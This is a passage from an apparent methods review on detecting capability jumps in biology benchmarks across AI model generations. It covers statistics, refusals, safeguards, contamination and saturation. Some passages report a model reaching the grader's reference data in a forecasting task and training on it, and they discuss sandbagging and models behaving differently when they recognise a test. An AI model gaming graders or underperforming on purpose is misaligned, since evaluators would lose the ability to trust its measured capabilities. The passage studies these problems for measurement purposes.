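| VCT | 322 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| MBCT | 200 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| VCT, second version, text only | 107 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| HPCT | 100 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| WCB | 96 | 5.1 | 12.8 |

The HPCT, which comes closest to the pathogens of most concern, is among the least sensitive and would miss a real ten-point gain nearly four times in ten.

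Longer tests would help detect small differences. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 items under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. That is about three times the length of the VCT and would require a lot of work from specialists.

Adding runs is cheaper than adding items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang's measurements also support adding runs, because they show that in paired comparisons the noise between runs is usually larger than the noise from the choice of items. Extra runs may help less on the VCT. If both models' scores varied as little between runs as SecureBio's ±0.3 implies, ten runs each would lower the smallest detectable difference only from 7 points to about 6.

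A step change is harder to establish than a difference, because the gain must also exceed the earlier trend. When an evaluator compares the latest gain with the previous one across three generations, the middle model's score enters both gains, so its error counts twice. If the three models are equally similar to one another, the standard error rises from 2.5 points for a single gain to about 4.3 points for the difference between the two gains. The latest gain would then have to be about 12 points larger than the previous one for the test to detect the change reliably. A longer series of models lowers this threshold.

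### Related items that err together

These formulas all assume that each item adds new information, but items that share a scenario or template, as in the WCB and LABBench2, don't. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for correlation between scores on items in the same group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

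*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared templates by repeatedly drawing 100 school mathematics problems from a larger pool and scoring a small model on them. When every problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval, which does not account for the grouping, contained the true score only about half the time.

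In the textbook formula, grouping multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items within a group. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. At a correlation of 0.74, LABBench2's 400 templated tasks on DNA sequences would carry as much information as 27 independent tasks, and at 0.04 as much as about 230. Finding where LABBench2 falls in that range requires item-level results.

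Clustered methods also work poorly when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, still short of 95%. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% when Qiu estimated the correlation beforehand, from other questions or from earlier models, and widened the intervals to match. A developer that keeps item-level results from previous generations could do this for its biology tests.

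### Agentic tests and very small samples

An agent's results vary a good deal between runs because a small early difference can lead to a completely different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, was set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a two- or three-point improvement measured from single runs may be noise.

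Scores also depend heavily on how evaluators count successes. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on its first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. Comparing a new model's best of five attempts with an old model's single attempt could therefore produce an 18.5-point jump even if the models were identical.

Biology's agentic tests have far fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, to calculate 95% intervals for each of ABC-Bench's three tasks. With ten runs per model, these intervals give some indication of how reliably a model performs those tasks, but no interval based on three hand-picked tasks can show much about agentic biology in general.

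The bootstrap and Miller's formula also give intervals of zero width when every score is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a perfect score on all ten runs of the liquid-handling task. Resampling those scores can only produce more perfect scores, and the $p(1-p)$ in Miller's formula is zero when $p$ is 1. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For ten successes in ten attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

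In simulated tests with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Those simulations included models with accuracies close to 0% and 100%, where the usual formula does worst. For a score of around 50% on the VCT, switching methods would change the interval very little.

The number of attempts matters much more for claims that a model can do a new kind of task. An old model that failed all ten attempts might still have a 20% success rate, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 11% of the time. Wang accepts that a single success can be informative if the problem, such as an important open problem, was practically impossible before. To show that a biology task was practically impossible for the old model, an evaluator has to run that model many more than ten times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025)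 used 64 trials per question, and even that leaves an interval of about 12 percentage points either side of a 50% success rate.

### Graders that are themselves models

Model graders introduce errors that a longer test does not average out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a sample of answers graded by both humans and the model. From this sample, evaluators estimate the grader's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true score is $\theta$, the grader will on average report

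$$q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose two models both have a true score of 50%, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Both models get a measured score of 50%. But if the grader accepts 15% of the new model's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more convincing, the new model gets 52.5%. Adding more items would only make an evaluator more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using a correction for grader error from one model on another, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make one of two nearly tied models falsely appear better.

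The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and ideology. In biology, this matters most for the WCB and the planning task in ABLE, which both use model graders.

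### Many tests at once

Developers usually run many biology tests on a new model. If the model is no better than its predecessor and an evaluator compares them on 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

or 46%. This counts apparent losses as well as gains; for gains alone it is about 26%. An evaluator who reports only the most impressive result will often be reporting noise.

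The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 tests, $z$ must then exceed about 2.9 instead of 1.96, and the smallest difference that the VCT can reliably detect rises from 7 points to about 9. The correction reduces false alarms but misses more real jumps. Evaluators can avoid most of these extra misses by naming one or two decisive tests before they see any results.

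Several tests can also provide strong evidence together when none does alone. Four independent tests that each give a $z$ of 1.6 have a combined $z$ of $4 \times 1.6/\sqrt{4} = 3.2$, which chance would rarely produce. Wang suggests pooling results across tests along these lines. Pooling only helps rule out chance, though, and a change in the test settings could still have raised all four scores.

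### How often developers report uncertainty

Reed and colleagues examined reports on three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included some version of the VCT, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Three reports are too few to estimate how often developers across the industry give such intervals. But Reed and colleagues chose these three because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers probably did no better.

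They judged the reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). It calls for a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and a statement of whether the developer compared automated graders with human graders or with other automated ones. All of the developers could have met these requirements without revealing anything hazardous. SecureBio's unexplained ±0.3 is a good reason to also ask developers to state whether the interval reflects variation across runs, items or both.

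## Were the old and new models tested under the same conditions?

A standard error accounts for chance but not for a change in test conditions. If a new model refuses fewer questions than its predecessor, has longer to think or has already seen some of the answers, its score can rise by ten points without any gain in latent capability. Repeating the test will reproduce the same increase. Ho and Berg consider benchmarks the only biorisk evaluations that people can easily compare over time and across developers. The format does make comparison easier, but two scores on the same benchmark may still not be comparable, and in biology this is often because of refusals.

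### Refusals in the GPT-5.5 assessment

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints, or saved versions, of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's biological content filters were off during that week at the API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. SecureBio ran the later checkpoint on its four question-and-answer tests with a very high thinking setting. The last column of the table uses refusal-corrected scores, which exclude questions a model refused to answer.

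| Test | GPT-5.5 score | Refused by GPT-5.5 | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score (share refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% ± 0.3% | None | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% ± 0.5% | None | Opus 4 (over half) |
| HPCT | 64.7% ± 0.2% | 0.1% | Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| WCB | 53.2% ± 0.6% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 (about 16% each) |

GPT-5.5 scored higher on the VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested. On each of the other tests, at least one older model did better on the questions it answered, but all of these older models refused far more questions than GPT-5.5 did.

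Suppose GPT-5.4 got 66% of its answered HPCT questions right, just above GPT-5.5's score. (SecureBio reports only that it was higher.) Counting every refusal as wrong lowers GPT-5.4's score to 43% and makes GPT-5.5 appear 22 points better. Leaving out the refusals makes GPT-5.5 appear one point worse. If GPT-5.4 had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 43%, with all the refused questions wrong, to 78%, with all of them right. For Opus 4, which answered fewer than one question in ten, the possible range covers almost the whole scale.

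The same reversal occurs on the WCB with published figures. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.5. Counting its refusals as wrong lowers it to about 48%, which puts it behind. (With only 96 questions, either difference could easily be noise.)

An invented example shows why both methods can mislead. A test has 60 ordinary questions and 40 sensitive ones, which are harder. Two models have the same ability, and each would get 42 of the ordinary questions and 16 of the sensitive ones right if it answered every question. The new model does answer every question, but the old one refuses 30 of the sensitive questions and gets 4 of the remaining 10 right.

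| Scoring method | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) | 58 of 100 (58%) | +12 points |
| Refusals left out | 46 of 70 (66%) | 58 of 100 (58%) | −8 points |
| Only questions both models answered | 46 of 70 (66%) | 46 of 70 (66%) | 0 |

Counting refusals as wrong understates the old model's ability, because it would have answered 12 of the 30 refused questions correctly. Leaving those questions out overstates its ability, because the remaining questions are easier. If the refused questions had been easier than the rest, leaving them out would have understated its ability instead.

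Comparing the models only on questions that both answered gives the correct result here, but it requires item-level results and excludes the questions that the old model refused. In biology, those are likely to be the questions evaluators care about most. On the HPCT, this method would also leave fewer than ten of the 100 questions for a comparison with Opus 4.

In agentic tests, it can even be hard to say what counts as a refusal. SecureBio scores ABC-Bench twice, once counting refusals as zeros and once excluding them. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but set no records. It wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at screening evasion, yet it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE's planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned some marks. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with such a statement, which left no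 runs to score for that task. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged GPT-5.5 about level with other frontier models on ABLE, but cautioned that the high refusal rate made it hard to draw conclusions.

Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the checkpoints. They found GPT-5.5's interpretation of two unpublished figures notably more complete than GPT-5.4's, but had difficulty comparing the models directly because the two had different guardrails.

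Some of the difference in refusals between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 probably comes from OpenAI's filters. SecureBio notes that, on a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.4's results included the effect of the filters but GPT-5.5's did not. When LatchBio gave GPT-5.5 routine biology tasks, 40% were refused because of blocks at the API and only 4% because of the model's own reasoning. If an evaluator tests one generation with the filters on and the next with them off, the difference between their results may mostly reflect the filters.

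### Safeguards that change after release

That separate test of refusals is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, which are benign or close to the boundary. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A block at the API counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models vote on whether the response contains the substance of what the prompt requested. They do not check whether the answer is correct, so BioTIER measures willingness rather than capability.

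On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts and grading on four models they had first tested in May.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May run | Hazardous prompts refused, July run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Results for three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks. API blocks accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in May but almost all of them in July, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Acceptance of benign prompts changed by no more than about two points for any model.

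SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which reports regular runs since 6 October 2026, shows later changes in how often models refused prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, about 28 more of the 144. It continued to refuse about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks at the API. If an evaluator had tested Opus 5.5 in late October and its successor a month later, and counted refusals as wrong answers, the looser filter could have looked like a jump in capability.

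Extra refusals can also cause the opposite error, hiding a real gain when a new generation is both more capable and more cautious. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the hazardous prompts, while the Gemini 3 models refused roughly half when Marshall and colleagues first tested them. Capability tests use different questions from BioTIER, so evaluators have to measure the size of this effect on each test.

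Some safeguards switch the user to a less capable model without a visible refusal. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do this when they detect certain biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that an update had cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. An evaluator who did not record the switches before the update would have credited some of the weaker model's answers to Fable 5. The score would then have risen after the update, although the underlying model was the same.

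Two product names may refer to the same model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of one new model, with Fable 5 restricted in areas such as biology and Mythos 5 available to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A gap between their biology scores would mostly reflect the effect of the safeguards.

### Thinking time, tools and the surrounding software

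Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, thinking time and other arrangements that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an example from outside biology of how much it can matter. (A system card, or model card, is the developer's published report on a model and its tests.) In one task, a model has to make code run faster. With the standard scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold one. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Changing the scaffold therefore improved Opus 4.6's result more than switching to Mythos Preview did. If evaluators had used the experimental scaffold only for Mythos Preview, they would have attributed part of the scaffold's improvement to the model.

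According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to reassess a model after six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model was not notably more capable on automated tests. Old scores go out of date as these methods improve, because they show what evaluators could get out of a model at the time, which may be less than they could get out of it now.

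Test conditions also include thinking time and the number of agents. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers two configurations, one that reasons before responding and one that responds directly, but reports dual-use results only for the first. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes single-agent and multi-agent modes, and uses the single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. Either choice is reasonable, but if a series of tests switched from one mode to the other, the scores before and after the switch would not be directly comparable.

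Evaluators can also remove safeguards before testing or use a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to refuse less. This gives a better estimate of latent capability, provided that both generations get the same treatment. In a trial where biologists wrote a virology protocol, Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only but does not use that label for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had its usual safeguards, some of the improvement may have come from greater willingness to help. Participants using these two models also had three days to complete up to 16 hours of work, while those using the earlier Opus 4.5 had four days. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results.

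Developers hold some of these conditions constant. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same implementations of its automated virology and screening-evasion tests as for earlier models. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, a comparison that is more trustworthy than one between scores from different organisations. xAI published Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 results side by side and, for the VCT, used only text questions. SecureBio gave every model on ABC-Bench the same agent software and tools, but OpenAI's filters were off only for the GPT-5.5 checkpoints.

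Two models can take the same test under different settings. While testing Mythos Preview's research skills, Anthropic found that a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word) even when they could handle a million. It re-ran Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. xAI found that its earlier refusal tests had used only the English prompts from a multilingual set, and warned that the corrected results were not directly comparable with the old ones. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing these errors, which outsiders would have had little chance of finding.

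### Why press reports give higher scores on the VCT

In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%. That is above SecureBio's highest score for any model, the 52.0% it measured for GPT-5.5 a month earlier. The newspaper doesn't name the models or say which questions they answered, but published results suggest where the range came from.

The top of the range matches the 61% that xAI reported for Grok 4.1. That score covers only the 101 text questions, whereas SecureBio's 52.0% covers all 322. A model that scored 61% on the text questions and 48% on those with images would score 52% overall, so the two figures could differ this much even if the models were equally capable. SecureBio also scores the text-only subset separately, and that score is the one comparable to xAI's.

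Anthropic's 57.4% for Mythos Preview comes from the multimodal test, which includes the images, so a different subset can't explain the whole range. Both the model and the organisation that ran the test are different here. Mythos Preview may be better at virology than GPT-5.5, but differences in thinking time or in how refusals were treated could also account for some of the five-point gap.

A looser scoring rule is a less likely explanation. Under the VCT's all-or-nothing rule, a model that scores 52% on questions with six statements gets about 90% of individual statements right, if its errors are independent. Partial credit for each statement would therefore produce scores near 90%, far above the reported range. Most likely, the newspaper combined results for different models, and at least the highest result came from the text-only subset.

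The distinction also affects comparisons with experts. Hindustan Times compares its range with the experts' average of 22%, as xAI does for Grok 4.1. But that average comes from the full test, where many questions require reading an image, so the ratio of 61 to 22 is not a reliable measure of how much better the model is. The test's name is not a reliable guide to which version was used either, since xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists both a "Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)" and a separate "Biosecurity VCT".

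### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination occurs when a model has access to test questions or answers, usually because they were in its training data. Suppose a model's true score is $\theta$, a share $c$ of the items has leaked, and the model recalls the answer to a leaked item with probability $r$ when it would otherwise have got it wrong. Its expected score is then

$$\theta + c\,r\,(1-\theta)$$

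If a model's true score is 50%, 10% of the test items have leaked into its training data, and it has an 80% chance of recalling each leaked answer, its measured score is 54%. That four-point difference could be mistaken for ordinary progress between generations. Newer models are more likely to have seen leaked items, because developers train them on more recent text and questions from an older test have had longer to spread.

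When Zhang and colleagues tested novices, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the few LAB-Bench questions they could find. A model with web search could find the same pages during a test, even if its training data didn't include them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably to prevent this.

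Answers can also leak from the test's own software. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic caught this and excluded the affected attempts from the final scores. The task did not involve biology, but agentic biology tests have the same weakness if they keep reference answers on the computer the model is using.

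Keeping questions private lowers the risk that models are trained on them, but doesn't remove it. SecureBio provides the VCT on request to organisations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety, including model developers. Developers need the questions to run the test themselves, so outsiders have to trust them to keep the questions out of training data.

An evaluator can check for contamination by writing new questions to the same specification and giving both sets to both models. Suppose the old model scores 45% on the original questions and 40% on the new ones, while the new model scores 57% and 44%. The old model's drop suggests that the new questions are about five points harder. The new model dropped 13 points, and contamination could explain the other eight. The new model's gain over the old one is 12 points on the original questions but only four on the new ones. Both gains need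 error bars, and the old model's drop measures difficulty alone only if that model is free of contamination.

Unpublished experimental data serve a similar purpose. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, to test Mythos Preview on unpublished sequences. The model receives a small set of measurements, predicts how other sequences will perform and designs new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the field. Over eight attempts, Mythos Preview's average exceeded the 75th percentile of human participants on both prediction and design, and it did moderately better than Opus 4.6. Memorised answers can't explain this result, so it is better evidence of a real gain than a similar rise on a public test. However, this is only one task, and neither average beat the best human participant.

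### Models that recognise a test

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike a refusal, a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so correcting for refusals will not catch it. If an old model held back and its successor did not, the successor would seem to have made a jump, while evaluators might miss a real jump if only the successor held back.

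A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic examined possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on dangerous-capability tests. It also used LAB-Bench biology questions in experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If the score rises under suppression, the model may have been sandbagging. A fall is harder to interpret, because changing a model's internal workings can also damage its performance. Unexpectedly poor results only on questions about dangerous subjects are another warning sign, but gaps in the model's training data could produce the same pattern.

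### Running old and new models in one set-up

The best remedy for most of these problems is to rerun the old and new models together, with the same questions, scoring rule, tools and thinking time. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, did this for 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each model ten times on each of eight benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period. Because every model took the same subset, the rise can't come from mixing text-only scores with scores on the full test. SecureBio's public dashboard now covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all scored with one standardised pipeline and identical configurations.

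Testing two models under identical settings can still be unfair to one of them. A scaffold designed for older models may hold back a newer one, and a limit of 200,000 tokens will hide any advantage that comes from handling a million. Evaluators can run each model twice, once in the same set-up for both and once in the best set-up they can find for it. The shared set-up is better for judging whether the model itself has improved, while the best set-up is more relevant to what a determined user could achieve. Running the models together also doesn't solve the problem of leaked questions.

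Evaluators can retest an old model only while it is still available. Developers eventually withdraw old models, and some test conditions disappear much sooner. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for just over a week, and only OpenAI can turn off its filters again. BioTIER shows that a model's safeguards may have changed even when the developer still offers it under the same name. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with a copy can keep running them.

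An evaluator can partly correct for a change in set-up by using a third model tested in both the old and new set-ups. Suppose a withdrawn model scored 40% in the old set-up, and its successor scores 52% in the new one. If the third model scored 35% in the old set-up and scores 41% in the new one, about six points of the successor's 12-point gain probably come from the change in set-up. This assumes that the change helps every model equally, which is doubtful when one model uses tools much better than another. Using several such models gives some idea of how far off the estimate might be.

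Keeping old models' full answers along with their scores also helps. Evaluators can't rerun a withdrawn model with more thinking time, but with its saved answers they can still apply a new scoring rule, separate refusals from mistakes, and compare the two generations on the questions both answered.

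## What can a test still show once models score near its ceiling?

Even when evaluators test two generations under identical conditions, they can miss a jump if both models answer nearly every question correctly. Suppose the old model scores 95 out of 100 and its successor scores 100, so their results differ on five questions. If the models were equally capable, all five differences would favor one model or the other by chance about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, even a perfect score would therefore not be a statistically significant improvement.

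### When a test counts as saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for saturation: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they lie close to the highest score anyone can reach in practice. If the scores cluster well below that level, the benchmark is only stagnant, and better models may spread them out again. Saturation doesn't depend on whether models beat human experts. The best models score more than twice the experts' average on the VCT, but at 52% to 57% they still have plenty of room to improve.

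To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}$$

Here $SE_{\Delta}$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index $S$ approaches 1 when that difference is small compared with its standard error. The claim that nearly half of 60 common text benchmarks show signs of saturation is based on the 29 that had an index of at least 0.7.

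That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of items in a test. It uses the square root of that number so that very large benchmarks don't dominate, so a test of 322 items counts as having about 18. If the five best models on such a test scored between 48% and 52%, the index would be 0.94, even though the models were still getting about half the questions wrong. With all 322 items, it would be 0.36. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but the order from least to most saturated changed little, so the order is more reliable than the count. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which scores have stalled below the true ceiling.

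Larger tests were less saturated, as expected if noise is part of the problem. Private tests were as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to determine whether keeping tests like the HPCT private protects them from saturation.

In biology, the older multiple-choice tests saturated first. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and the widely used parts of LAB-Bench largely saturated in June 2025. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology, as saturated. SecureBio's four question-and-answer tests still left room for higher scores in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored between 52% and 65% on them. Agentic tests can saturate one task at a time, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 saturated ABC-Bench's liquid-handling task.

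Evaluators can still use a saturated test to check smaller models, whose scores are further from the ceiling. The test can also reveal a problem with the test conditions. If a new flagship model scores 80% where its predecessor scored 97%, evaluators should look for refusals, a software fault or deliberate underperformance before they conclude that it has less knowledge.

### Why equal gains in ability look smaller near the top

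Log-odds offer a way to compare gains at different points on the scale. The log-odds of a score $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. A model that improves from 90% to 95% goes from 9 right answers per wrong one to 19:

$$\ln 19 - \ln 9 = \ln\frac{19}{9} \approx 0.75$$

On a log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, a rise from 90% to 95% is about the same size as a rise from 50% to 68%. The first rise takes a model from 9 right answers per wrong one to 19, and the second takes it from 1 to about 2.1. Both are gains of about 0.75 on the scale.

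If every generation improved by this amount, starting from 50%, the scores would be about 68%, 82%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. A chart of those scores would show progress slowing almost to a halt, even though ability kept rising at the same rate. A real jump would also be hard to see. If the model after the one at 95% improved by twice the usual amount, it would score 99% instead of 98%, a difference of about one question on a 100-item test.

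The smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. On a 100-item test, an unpaired comparison of scores of 50% and 68% gives a $z$ of 2.6, while a comparison of 90% and 95% gives 1.3.

Log-odds are the right scale when all the items are about equally hard and a model's chance of solving one follows a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the items' difficulty. Because $b$ is the same for both models, the difference in their log-odds equals the difference in their abilities.

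Many tests don't fit this description. Suppose that 90 of a test's 100 items are routine and the other ten need a skill that the old model lacks. If the score rises from 90% to 95%, the new model has learned to solve half of those ten, which may matter far more than a log-odds gain of 0.75 suggests. On multiple-choice tests, the calculation also has to allow for guessing, because a model that knows nothing would score about 25% on questions with four options.

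Near 100%, the log-odds scale also magnifies accidental differences in score. On a 100-item test, a rise from 98% to 99% means one more question marked correct, yet it counts as a gain of 0.70, almost as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The model may have guessed that answer, or the official answer may be wrong.

### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score that a good model can reach. If a share $w$ of the items have a wrong official answer, and a model never gives those wrong answers, its measured score is

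$$(1-w)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is now its true accuracy on the sound items. With $w$ at 18%, a perfect model scores 82%. A rise in true accuracy from 90% to 95% then appears as a rise from 74% to 78%, and few people would suspect that a test with scores in the seventies was close to saturation. Applying log-odds to those raw scores would recover less than a third of the true gain, because the calculation would assume a ceiling of 100%.

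Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from questions that existing models had failed. This filter can raise the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and that models fail all of these but only 15% of the sound ones. About 190 questions pass the filter, and 26% of them have wrong official answers.

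In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

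FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to the biology, chemistry and health questions, and started a rolling version of the test with corrections. The two rates come from different methods, and a contradiction in the literature doesn't always mean the official answer is wrong. Even the lower rate would be more than enough to hide a typical gain between model generations.

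In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which graders ignore, so not all of the nearly three-quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the initial check, 38% had a wrong official answer.

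The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 7 to 10 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.0% on the original test and 38.8% on the corrected one, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 39.0% and 46.8%. The gain between generations is 9 points on the original test and 8 on the corrected one, but an evaluator who compared Opus 4.5's original score with Opus 4.6's corrected score would report a jump of about 17 points. Some of the increase from the corrections may be circular, because the experts who made the final decisions had seen several models' answers. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested.

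Models can help find errors in answer keys with less effort. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 official answers, and 125 of its objections stood after a further check. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve tested models by two to three points and barely changed their order. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve gave the same answer. Claude's objection stood for 59 of these, and in 45 cases it chose the same answer as the others. This agreement could mean that the key is wrong or that the models share a misconception, and clinicians have not yet decided which.

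The answer keys of older tests can contain much simpler mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found that MMLU, a long-established general knowledge test, had wrong answers marked as correct on easy virology questions. These errors probably arose when software misread a textbook's student materials.

### What transcripts reveal after the scores converge

When two models both solve a problem, how they solve it may still show which is more capable. Each model's transcript is the full record of its attempt, including its visible reasoning, messages and use of tools. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether evaluators can use this information.

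The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight from one period as references for judging eight from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers derived the true ranking from the remaining, harder items using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. They withheld these harder items from the prediction methods, which used transcripts from up to 100 saturated items. They included only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so that a model's score could not reveal its ability.

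The most successful method is pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same problem and decides which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first one. Comparisons between reference models show how the judge's choices relate to known differences in ability. Comparing a new model with the reference models then places it on the same scale.

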